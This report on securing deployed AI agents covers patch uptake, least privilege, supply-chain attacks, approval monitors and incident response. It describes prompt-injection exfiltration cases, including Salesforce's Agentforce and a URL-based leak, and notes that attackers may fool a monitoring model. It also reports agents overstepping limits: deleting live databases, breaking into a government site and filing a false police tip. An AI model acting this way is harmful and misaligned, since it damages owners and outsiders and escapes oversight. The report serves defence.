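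For a self-hosted agent, even a quick update may not be enough. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw usually has all the privileges of the person running it and can edit its own code and settings. An injection could turn off a security feature, and a later update might not turn it back on. Some developers instead run the whole agent inside a restricted environment because, as Pirch and colleagues put it, retrofitting security into an existing agent is "difficult and error-prone". Their tests of NemoClaw showed that this helps only partly.

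Nobody can repair an open-weight model on other people's computers. Its developer can release a better version, but the old files keep working, and so do attacks on them. Versions that others have adapted from the original don't inherit the improvement either. An agent's owner benefits from this permanence because the agent won't change its behaviour overnight, but an attacker can practise on an exact copy for as long as the owner keeps using the model. The owner can still use rules outside the model to restrict what the agent does.

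### How many owners install the fix?

The best measurements are of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. An agent can use Ollama to run its model, but Ollama isn't itself an agent. It has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach an exposed copy over the internet can use it. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for exposed copies every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and found them at a total of 152,137 addresses.

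Of the addresses running a version older than the fix for a security flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded when checked again on the last day, depending on which of five flaws was considered. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, so between about a third and 70% were still running an old version.

Over the same period, the overall share of old versions often fell. For a flaw that could expose login tokens, the share of vulnerable versions fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. This happened because old installations went offline and new ones started with newer software, not because owners were patching. Some new installations were still out of date, though, and for one of the oldest flaws the share of vulnerable versions rose from 7.9% to 9.3%.

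The true upgrade rate could be somewhat higher than 3%, because an owner who upgraded and then moved to a new address would count as having disappeared. People who leave Ollama open to the internet are also probably less careful than those who don't, and some of the exposed copies may be decoys that researchers run to observe attackers. Even allowing for these errors, the true rate is probably too low to be reassuring.

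Xu and colleagues also found copies of Llama 3 on 360 of the 362 days with data, even though Meta had released its successor, Llama 3.1, about seven months before the study began.

The available figures for OpenClaw are only snapshots. Its developers fixed several serious flaws on 29 January 2026, including one that let an attacker take over the agent if the user clicked a malicious link. SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, scanned for exposed copies soon afterwards. According to HEAL Security, 78% of those copies were still running older versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard considered 63% of the deployments it observed vulnerable. The reports don't explain the difference, but both figures are majorities.

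A separate scan in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* recorded the name displayed on 17,470 control panels. Only 8.8% displayed "OpenClaw", and the rest displayed one of the project's two earlier names. The project took its current name on the day it released the fixes, so the other 91% were probably unpatched. As with Ollama, a single scan can't show whether those owners later updated their agents or switched them off.

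### Why removing access is harder than patching

Unlike a patch, which is supposed to leave everything people want intact, removing a permission deliberately takes away something the agent could do, and somebody may rely on it. If the recruiting agent loses access to old applications, it can no longer recognise a candidate who applied two years ago. Perhaps nobody asked for this feature, but a manager has come to expect it.

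The owner often can't look up which permissions the agent uses, especially if the agent shares an employee's account. Even good logs are a less reliable guide to the permissions an agent needs than to those ordinary software needs. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. An agent could therefore still need a permission it hasn't used for months.

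Ordinary software usually stops with an error when it loses access to a file. An agent may look for another way to finish the task. If it can't open the customer database, it might use an old spreadsheet it finds in someone's email and produce a plausible but outdated answer. So the owner has to check the quality of the agent's work as well as whether the agent still runs.

Incentives also discourage tightening access. Someone who removes a permission and breaks a report hears about it the same day, but nobody finds out if the removal prevents a theft. This makes it tempting to restore all the old access after the first complaint, when restoring one permission would be enough.

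### An order of work

A sensible order is to remove unused access, separate reading from acting, restrict outgoing connections, replace shared credentials, and only then redesign the agent. The early steps take little work and reduce the damage from an attack regardless of the later design.

Limits on the most dangerous actions shouldn't wait, however. An O'Reilly article recommends sorting an agent's actions by the worst harm each could do, then restricting the most harmful ones with fixed rules. A procurement agent might need human approval for payments above $10,000 and be blocked from making any above $50,000. The recruiting agent's owner could start this week by blocking all emails except the standard invitation, then work through the longer list.

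*Removing unused access* requires a record of what the agent does. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises advice from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend that companies already running agents collect at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour. The same data can show which permissions the agent uses, but a month of data can miss a task that runs once a quarter. Suspending a permission is safer than deleting the account behind it, because the owner can reverse a suspension in minutes.

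David C passes on a rule for *separating reading from acting* that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While the recruiting agent reads a CV, it should have no more power than the applicant. The map-reduce pattern would achieve this, as long as the part that sends the invitations never reads free text written by the part that reads the CVs, and the two share no memory.

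*Restricting outgoing connections* means listing the destinations an agent may contact and blocking the rest. The list has to be kept accurate, as Salesforce found with its Agentforce product in 2025. Researchers put hidden instructions in a public web form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, it sent customer data to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about $5. Even an accurate list can fail if a site on it lets strangers read what the agent posts there.

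*Replacing shared credentials* gives each agent its own account, preferably with keys that expire quickly. One common mistake would be to copy all the old account's permissions to the new one. Another is to leave the old key active because nobody knows what else uses it, which lets an attacker who has the key keep using it. For a general assistant whose tasks vary too much for one short list of permissions, the O'Reilly article suggests granting access for a single action and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. That limits what the agent can reach, but code the agent writes and runs still needs a sandbox.

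This fourth step sometimes has to come first. If the agent shares an employee's account, the agent's owner can't tell which permissions the agent uses until it has its own account.

*Redesign* is worthwhile when the same kind of flaw keeps coming back. OpenClaw tried to decide whether a command was allowed by examining its text. Attackers found other ways to write forbidden commands, such as splitting them across lines or abbreviating an option, and each trick needed its own patch. By April 2026, this part of the software accounted for 77 security advisories, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. Replacing free-form commands with a small set of fixed tool calls would remove the need to guess what a command does, and a design like CaMeL would go further by fixing the agent's plan in advance. The usual danger is that the company keeps the old agent running too, because the new one can't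 do everything it did.

### When an update carries the attack

Installing updates promptly, though good advice, exposed thousands of systems to an attack in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a Python package that gives software a single way to call models from many providers. Other AI tools, including agent frameworks and MCP servers, depend on LiteLLM and install it automatically. Developers usually download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry.

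JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the attack began with a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Attackers published this version, and LiteLLM's automated build system downloaded it. It stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the attackers used to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

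In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), acknowledge three factors in their own build process that contributed to the incident. All steps of the build ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. The publishing credentials were long-lived and stored in that environment. The build also always fetched the latest version of Trivy instead of a fixed one. The first two are failures of least privilege in a system unrelated to prompt injection.

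The first malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and the second, 1.82.8, thirteen minutes later. Both searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 was worse because it included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that never use LiteLLM. A bug in this file made Python start more and more copies of itself until machines crashed. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* credits the bug with making the attack visible.

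Accounts differ on how long the packages were available and how many people downloaded them.

| Source | Time online | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk, a security company | About 3 hours | Not given |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is probably the most reliable source on timing because PyPI itself blocked the packages. By its account, the first report of malware came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is after FutureSearch says the packages were blocked. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives the longest estimate. PyPI's download count works out to roughly 800 a minute and FutureSearch's to 1,000, so most of the difference between their totals comes from the length of time each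 covers. An automated build system may download the same package many times a day, so neither total measures the number of victims.

The owner of a system that may have been compromised should assume it was exposed for the longest plausible period. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected. They have to replace every secret on the machine, because a stolen password can still work after the package is deleted.

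Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, avoided getting a malicious version of LiteLLM because the image specified exact versions of its components. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages depending directly on LiteLLM would have allowed a malicious version to be installed. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whichever version was latest.

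PyPI now recommends a "cooldown", a setting that ignores packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both malicious versions, but it would also delay urgent fixes by three days. PyPI therefore advises combining it with a tool that finds known flaws and lets security updates through early. The registry can also make changes that protect all users without any effort from them. In July 2026, it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with stolen credentials can't tamper with old versions that people trust (Willison, 2026).

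### Do vendors disclose flaws or fix them quietly?

Owners can act only on flaws they hear about. In conventional software, a publicly known flaw usually gets a CVE number, an identifier in a shared catalogue that scanning tools can match against installed versions. The maker or a researcher may also publish an advisory explaining the flaw and how to fix it.

Open-source agent projects often disclose many vulnerabilities. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and a second wave of reports arrived while the developers were still merging patches for the first. It is hard for an owner to act on so many advisories. Prioritizing them by severity can mislead, because the researchers found three flaws, none rated critical, that together let an attacker run any command on the user's computer without logging in.

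Flaws in tool servers are recorded less consistently. Of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected, 35 came from the US government's catalogue of CVE entries and 18 came only from ordinary bug reports. A scanner that relies on the catalogue would miss those 18. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the internet, found no standard channel for reporting flaws at the time of measurement.

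Some makers release a fix before the flaw is publicly disclosed. n8n is a tool for automating workflows, often with AI. According to the blog post *Ni8mare*, n8n fixed a maximum-severity flaw on 18 November 2025, seven weeks before its public disclosure on 7 January 2026. Arctic Wolf's *CVE-2026-21858* dates the fix to January, so the length of the delay is uncertain. If the earlier date is right, users had time to update before most attackers knew about the flaw, but no urgent reason to do so. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* cites a count of 59,559 affected installations four days after the disclosure.

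Vendors that host their AI systems have less need to publish the flaws they fix, since their customers have nothing to install. Some publish them anyway. Microsoft gave a CVE number to a 2025 flaw that let attackers use an email to extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, although it had already fixed the service. There seems to be no public count of the flaws that hosted vendors have fixed without telling anyone, and outsiders would have trouble making one. A silent fix protects customers from then on, but it gives them no reason to check whether someone exploited the flaw earlier.

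The CVE system also fits prompt injection poorly. A CVE entry lists a specific flaw, the versions that have it, and usually a version that fixes it. No release fixes a model's general tendency to follow malicious instructions, so disclosures mostly cover the surrounding software.

### What earlier retrofits suggest

Security engineers have repaired large systems that were already in use. SQL injection remained common for more than a decade after researchers described it in 1998, although developers had a complete fix for most of that time. It became less common when the tools developers used to build websites began applying the fix automatically.

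Encrypting web traffic went faster. Without encryption, anyone on the same network can read or alter a web page on its way to the visitor. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that started offering free certificates for encrypted sites in late 2015, reported that under 40% of page loads were encrypted when it launched, about 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. Its software made switching easy by obtaining and renewing certificates automatically, and browsers gave site owners a reason to switch when they began labelling unencrypted pages as "not secure".

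The scans of Ollama give a small hint of how far automation can reach. Among the exposed machines that also answered encrypted web requests, 49% had a Let's Encrypt certificate, so many people who left their model server open to strangers had still set up encryption.

Retrofitting went badly for home devices. In 2016, the Mirai malware spread through cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues found that it infected around 600,000 devices at its peak. Its operators used them to flood other systems with traffic, including those of a company that many popular websites relied on. The fix was simple, but many devices had no automatic updates, and on some the owner couldn't change the password. Most owners also had no reason to act, because their cameras still worked and the attacks harmed other people.

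| Problem | Complete fix? | Who had to act | Did they suffer if they didn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Yes | Website developers | Often, through data breaches |
| Unencrypted web traffic | Yes, for data in transit | Website owners, with free automated tools | Yes, once browsers warned visitors |
| Default passwords on home devices | Yes | Manufacturers and device owners | Rarely |
| Prompt injection in hosted agents | No | The provider, and customers for permissions | Often |
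| Prompt injection in self-hosted agents | No | Each owner | Often, though strangers may suffer too |

Mirai shows that a complete fix isn't enough if nobody can deliver it and owners have little reason to want it. Hosted agents are much easier to fix because a provider can update millions of users within days. Self-hosted agents look more like the cameras Mirai infected. Techzine reports that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default, and the scans found tens of thousands of exposed copies. But OpenClaw owners have a stronger reason to update than the camera owners had, because their own files and accounts are at risk.

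Cloud and hosting companies may also be able to help owners secure their systems. In a study by Xu and colleagues, ten of these companies accounted for 47% of the observations of exposed Ollama servers. Those companies could warn a large share of the owners, though the owners would still have to act.

None of the earlier problems is a good precedent for one that lacks a fix. Some attacks will work even against an updated model, so the harm still depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Central updates are much less useful for limiting those permissions. The provider can choose safer settings for new customers, but it doesn't know whether a particular company's recruiting agent needs access to six years of job applications, so someone at the company has to find out.

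## Supervising agents, stopping them and recovering

Even an agent with carefully limited permissions can misuse the ones it has, because of an attack or a mistake. The owner then has to notice the damage and undo it, as companies have long done with employees' mistakes, but an agent can make hundreds of mistakes before anyone looks.

### What human approval catches

In the simplest form of supervision, the harness pauses before a tool call and asks a person to approve it. This works when an action is obviously wrong. A user who had asked for an out-of-office reply would almost certainly have rejected a resignation letter. It works badly when a harmful action looks routine. Few developers would check whether the address in a ping command contains a secret key, and a recruiter can't tell from a high score that the CV contained a hidden instruction.

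Approval also takes time. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites research by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. Over four weeks, coding agents in the research asked to run about 1.28 million commands while working on about 132,000 requests, or almost ten commands per request. If someone spent ten seconds checking each command, the checks would take about 3,600 hours, which is full-time work for 22 people over those four weeks.

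People who see many similar prompts, nearly all of them harmless, tend to start approving them without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't reveal this, because if 99 of every 100 requests are sensible, a careful reviewer approves 99% and a reviewer who always clicks "yes" approves 100%. Better signs of fatigue are approvals that come too quickly for anyone to have read the request, and growing use of options such as "always allow". An owner can also test reviewers by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse, as long as the harness discards it even if they approve it.

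Approval therefore works best when the agent rarely has to ask for it. Help Net Security summarises advice from specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, who would send every high-impact action to a person, even when the system is confident the action is safe. Low-impact actions could run unattended when confidence is high.

### Can a person always be involved?

American officials disagreed about how closely people should supervise agents at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wants agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges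 and continuous monitoring.

"In the loop" could mean that a person approves every action, or only that a person assigns the task and can stop the agent. If Phogat meant the first, the number of approvals needed supports Rojas's position for any agent that takes many actions. If he meant the second, he and Rojas may largely agree. But monitoring also needs staff to read the reports and investigate the alerts, and an agency with too few people to approve actions may also have too few to notice when monitoring finds a problem.

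### Letting a second model approve

A second model can take over routine approvals, as in Claude Code. It keeps up with the agent and doesn't get tired, but it sometimes allows harmful actions or blocks harmless ones.

Even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 128 of BeyondTrust's 1.28 million commands, or one in 10,000, were harmful. A second model that caught 90% of these would miss about 13. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless commands, it would raise about 12,800 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A person reviewing those alarms would soon be as tired as before.

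An attacker can also try to fool both models at once, much as Nasr and colleagues fooled detectors. The harness can make this harder by showing the second model only the user's request and the proposed action, not the web page or email the agent has just read. But the second model then has less context for judging the action, and the action itself may still contain the attacker's words. In guidance from October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies advise developers to test their monitors by attacking them, and to assume that an agent's output may contain exploits aimed at the monitors (The National Law Review, 2026).

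### A separate identity for each agent

When something goes wrong, investigators first have to find out which agent did it. A BeyondTrust expert argues that they should ask whose credentials the agent used before asking why it acted. If the agent has its own account, investigators can identify it from the logs, and the owner can switch it off without locking out an employee. Rojas also opposes letting agents inherit their users' access rights.

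Public guidance on this is at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation in February 2026, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. David Soto, head of information security at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting".

Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a key leaks. In October 2026, OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that someone might have obtained their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers. Lebanon24 reports that the leak affected 1.4% of users, and that some complained of unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key can cancel it, usually at the request of an account holder who may not know about the leak.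 A key that expires after an hour stops working even if nobody notices the leak, though this helps little if new keys keep leaking.

### Logs the agent can't change

The AWS and SANS specialists recommend copying every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can edit. The log should include actions that the reference monitor blocked, because a series of them can show what an agent was trying to do before it found a way.

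Asking the agent for an explanation is a poor substitute, because the model writes the explanation afterwards and it can be plausible but inaccurate.

Good logs also let an owner respond more narrowly to an incident. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a company unable to tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than necessary. But a complete log of the recruiting agent's activity would contain every CV it has read. The log therefore needs its own access rules, and the company has to reconcile keeping evidence with its duty to delete applicants' data.

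### Noticing unusual behaviour

With a month of logs, an owner can build a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour, such as which data it opens, how often, and the order of its tool calls. The AWS and SANS specialists advise against reusing software for agents that was designed to detect unusual behaviour by people. Such software may flag a coding agent's routine work as an attack when the agent starts many programs at once.

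They would start with the riskiest agents, which would then run for the recommended 30 days without a finished baseline. The specialists would address this by blocking every tool call that the rules don't explicitly allow, a safeguard that works from the first day.

A baseline also treats whatever happened during that month as normal, including an attack already in progress. It can miss an attack that uses familiar actions, such as the fraudulent payments in the procurement scenario. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment and found repeated calls for more guidance, so owners can't yet rely on an established method.

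A simpler method is to plant canaries, which are items that no legitimate task requires, such as a fake applicant's file in a folder the recruiting agent should never open. If the agent opens the file, it has probably gone outside its task. Canaries raise few false alarms and need no baseline, but they catch only agents that touch them.

### How much damage 600 actions can do

An agent that takes one harmful action per second will have taken 600 by the time someone stops it ten minutes later. Some agents are much faster. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code that averaged about 466 files a second. How much the number of actions matters depends on the kind of action.

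| 600 actions of this kind | What the owner can do afterwards | What helps most beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to documents with saved versions | Restore the earlier versions | Keep the agent from deleting old versions |
| Deletions from a database | Restore a backup and lose whatever people added since | Frequent backups stored elsewhere |
| Payments | Ask the banks to reverse them, with uncertain success | A limit on total spending |
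| Emails containing private data | Warn the people affected | A limit on recipients, messages and attachments |

Undoing 600 mistaken edits may take little more work than undoing six, because one command can restore every document. Undoing them quickly still matters, since people and other agents may act on the wrong information in the meantime. If an agent sets every stock level to zero, the owner can restore the numbers, but by then the company may have ordered goods it doesn't need.

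Stopping the agent after ten minutes instead of twenty would halve the number of emails sent but wouldn't recall any of them. A limit of five messages an hour would cut the number from 600 to five. A single message could still carry the whole applicant database, so the owner also has to restrict attachments.

### Stopping an agent

The AWS and SANS specialists recommend acting in four places at the same time:

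- revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its open sessions, because some sessions continue after a key stops working;
- block its outgoing connections;
- disable its tools and freeze its current state, so that investigators can examine it;
- restrict access to the data and record more detail in the logs.

They also recommend circuit breakers, rules that automatically suspend an agent once it crosses a threshold, such as 50 deletions in a minute. They don't expect an agent to stop and reconsider when it sees a warning, as a person might. Automatic suspension will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which is acceptable for an agent that can delete records but less so for one that keeps a hospital's appointments running.

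Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop what it started. It may have scheduled a program to run later, copied a key to another machine or passed instructions to another agent. The October guidance therefore tells operators to pause similar agents and look for anything that could restore the stopped agent's access. The owner also has to check the agent's memory and settings before restarting it.

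### What the PocketOS deletion shows about backups

In spring 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account. During a routine task, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

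The agent looked for a key that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web domains, but it also worked for every other operation at Railway, including deletion. The agent assumed it was deleting only test data. It took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

| Missing step | What happened | What the step would have changed |
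|---|---|---|
| A key with narrow permissions | A key for managing domains could delete storage | Railway would have refused the request |
| Keys kept out of the agent's reach | The agent found the key in a file it could read | The agent would have had no key to use |
| Approval of destructive actions | Railway asked for no confirmation | A person could have refused |
| Backups stored elsewhere | The backups were in the deleted volume | PocketOS could have restored the data itself |

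Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the damage had taken nine seconds, so fast detection wouldn't have helped. The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. It later quoted similar rules while explaining what it had done wrong, which shows that a rule in the prompt is a weak guarantee of what an agent will do.

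More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered, but PocketOS had no way to ensure that it would be. Crane has an interest in blaming his suppliers, though Railway's chief executive agreed that such a deletion shouldn't have been possible. But PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could read it, and Railway's documentation explained that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

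Even with a newer model, an owner needs independent backups. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5, which did well in prompt injection tests, mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data. An owner should keep a copy that none of the agent's credentials can reach, and practise restoring it to find out how much data would be missing.

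### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in "super intelligence training and evaluation". "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order had told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

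| Stage | Number of practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Restrict the agent's access, assess risks before starting |
| Detect | 2 | Monitor the model, harness, computer and network, and test the monitors |
| Respond | 2 | Preserve evidence, shut down the affected agents |
| Recover | 1 | Rebuild from verified copies, check containment before restarting |
| Report | 3 | Notify affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

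The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as particularly concerned about unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. A company that uses an agent for recruitment can still borrow many of the practices, such as replaying the incident against the strengthened controls before restarting, to check that they would have caught it. PocketOS could do this by attempting the same deletion on a copy of its system.

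The practices focus on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection, because they count those as instructed. The BeyondTrust expert objects that responders often can't tell at first whether an action was instructed, because they can see which account acted but not why.

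This criticism of the definition is fair, but some guidance still covers prompt injection. The agencies distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, for which NIST already has recommendations, and they acknowledge that the two can overlap. An owner can avoid the problem by taking the same first steps in both cases and determining the cause later. The distinction matters more for statistics and reporting, where similar damage could be counted in different categories.

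Parnes (2026), an executive at Mitiga, which sells security services, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under the guidance, operators should notify outside organisations whose systems an agent has compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them. But the guidance is voluntary and addresses the agent's operator, so an outside victim depends on that operator to detect the incident and report it promptly.

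### How long victims waited to hear

Two incidents from 2026 suggest that victims may wait months to be notified. The reported delays were 84 and 72 days, but neither figure is exactly the time from the incident to the notification.

The 84 days are the reported delay between an OpenAI agent breaking into an Australian government website and OpenAI emailing the agency. The website had statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the American date of the break-in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Using Australian dates for both events, the delay was 83 days.

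The 72 days are how long Anthropic took to discover that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to the police statement, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent.

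| Interval | Medicare website | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| From the action to its discovery | At most 54 days | 72 days |
| From discovery to notification | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion within minutes because his own product had stopped working. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such signal, because their agents had acted on other people's systems during internal tests. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only after the Hugging Face incident, when it searched the records of billions of earlier runs. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, that search would probably have found nothing.

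Such incidents are also hard to find because they are rare. Lebanon24 reports that an AI laboratory found six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. That is too many records to read by hand, so the search relies on automated monitors, which make errors.

The false tip about a Philadelphia murder did little harm because the police's website marked it as spam. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to fill in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Blocking all form submissions would have prevented the incident without relying on the model to judge what was destructive.

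In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least another 29 days after the discovery to send an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The staff read it almost 36 hours later and took the website offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. Until then, anyone who found the same flaw could have used it.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). That could remove most of the 29 days, but not the 54 days before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

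## Getting secure defaults adopted across the market

An owner who follows all of this advice protects only their own agents. Scans of Ollama and OpenClaw suggest that many people keep whatever they first installed, so the security of deployed systems depends heavily on the default settings vendors ship. Vendors compete mainly on what their agents can do, and some of the harm from a badly secured agent falls on people who didn't buy it.

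### Why careful owners aren't enough

A restricted agent looks worse in a demonstration because it asks for permission, can't open some files and fails at tasks that a rival completes. CaMeL, for example, solves somewhat fewer of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks than an undefended agent. A buyer may notice that gap within days, but can't easily see how well either agent would resist a skilled attacker. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. If buyers can't recognise the safer product, they won't pay extra for it, and vendors have little reason to build it.

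Most vendors publish too little about safety for buyers to compare products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index of 30 agent products. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation.

Better information wouldn't solve the problem of harm to outsiders. Parnes counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the likely total above 80. About half reached an outside party. The incidents happened during training and testing, so they don't show how often customers' agents harm outsiders. But the victims had no say in how the developers restricted those agents.

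Suppose that letting the recruiting agent email anyone saves the company that owns it £10,000 a year compared with the restricted version, but causes an average of £15,000 a year in harm. The company bears £5,000 of that harm, and applicants whose data leaks bear the other £10,000. The company therefore gains £5,000 a year by leaving the agent unrestricted, even though everyone together loses £5,000, and it would still have this incentive if it were perfectly informed. To change that, somebody has to make the restriction cheaper or make the company pay for more of the harm.

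| Instrument | Who has to act | Does it reach agents already in use? | When it applies | Evidence for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor defaults | Vendors, by choice | If the vendor changes existing users' settings | Any time | Small tests favour sandboxing |
| Technical standards | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | If owners apply them | Some now, others still in draft | Very little |
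| Procurement | Suppliers that want the contract | Mostly at renewal | With each contract | Very little |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software that users in the EU install | Reporting duties do, most others don't | September 2026 and December 2027 | Too early to tell |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers in listed fields | Only after a significant design change | December 2027 and August 2028 | None yet |
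| Audits of developers | Developers that a law covers or that volunteer | Indirectly | Depends on the law or agreement | Few developers report outside evaluations |
| Civil liability | Whoever a court holds responsible | Partly | After harm has happened | Very little |
| Insurance | Policyholders | At renewal | With each policy | Some insurers are withdrawing |

### Defaults that vendors can change

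Vendors could act fastest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes several protections that vendors already offer. Users can choose which tools an agent may use for a task, grant one-time access to sensitive information, or have the agent browse while logged out. But most of these are optional, and someone who has never heard of logged-out browsing won't turn it on.

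OpenAI has described a check on links that works without any decision by the user. The agent can't automatically fetch a web address that isn't already in a public index. If an injection tells the agent to put an applicant's phone number in an address, that address will almost certainly be new, so the software blocks it. An attacker with ten indexed pages, one for each digit, might still get the agent to spell out the number by visiting them in order, but that would be slower and easier to notice.

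Sandboxing has the best evidence of any default because it made the clearest difference in the tests by Pirch and colleagues. Nanobot did well in those tests with its sandbox on, but it ships with the sandbox off. Its developers could protect less careful users by changing that one setting.

Logged-out browsing is harder to make the default for everything, because people often want a browser agent to use their accounts. The agent could still start logged out, and the user could log it in to one site at a time. Confirmation requests work only if they are rare. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who click through them may create an illusion of oversight. It also notes that withdrawing permissions after every task is poorly suited to recurring work, such as updating a calendar each day from an inbox.

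A default can also fail in ways its designer didn't expect. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that lists of permitted commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already approved. In other cases, the agent's own output had changed the limits of its sandbox. Vendors therefore need to test their default settings against attacks before relying on them.

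Changing the defaults for existing users is harder than for new ones because it may break work that people depend on. A vendor could announce a date for the change, show each user what will stop working, and require users to explicitly choose the old setting if they want to keep it. Some agents would remain exposed, but their owners would have chosen that.

### Standards and who is responsible for what

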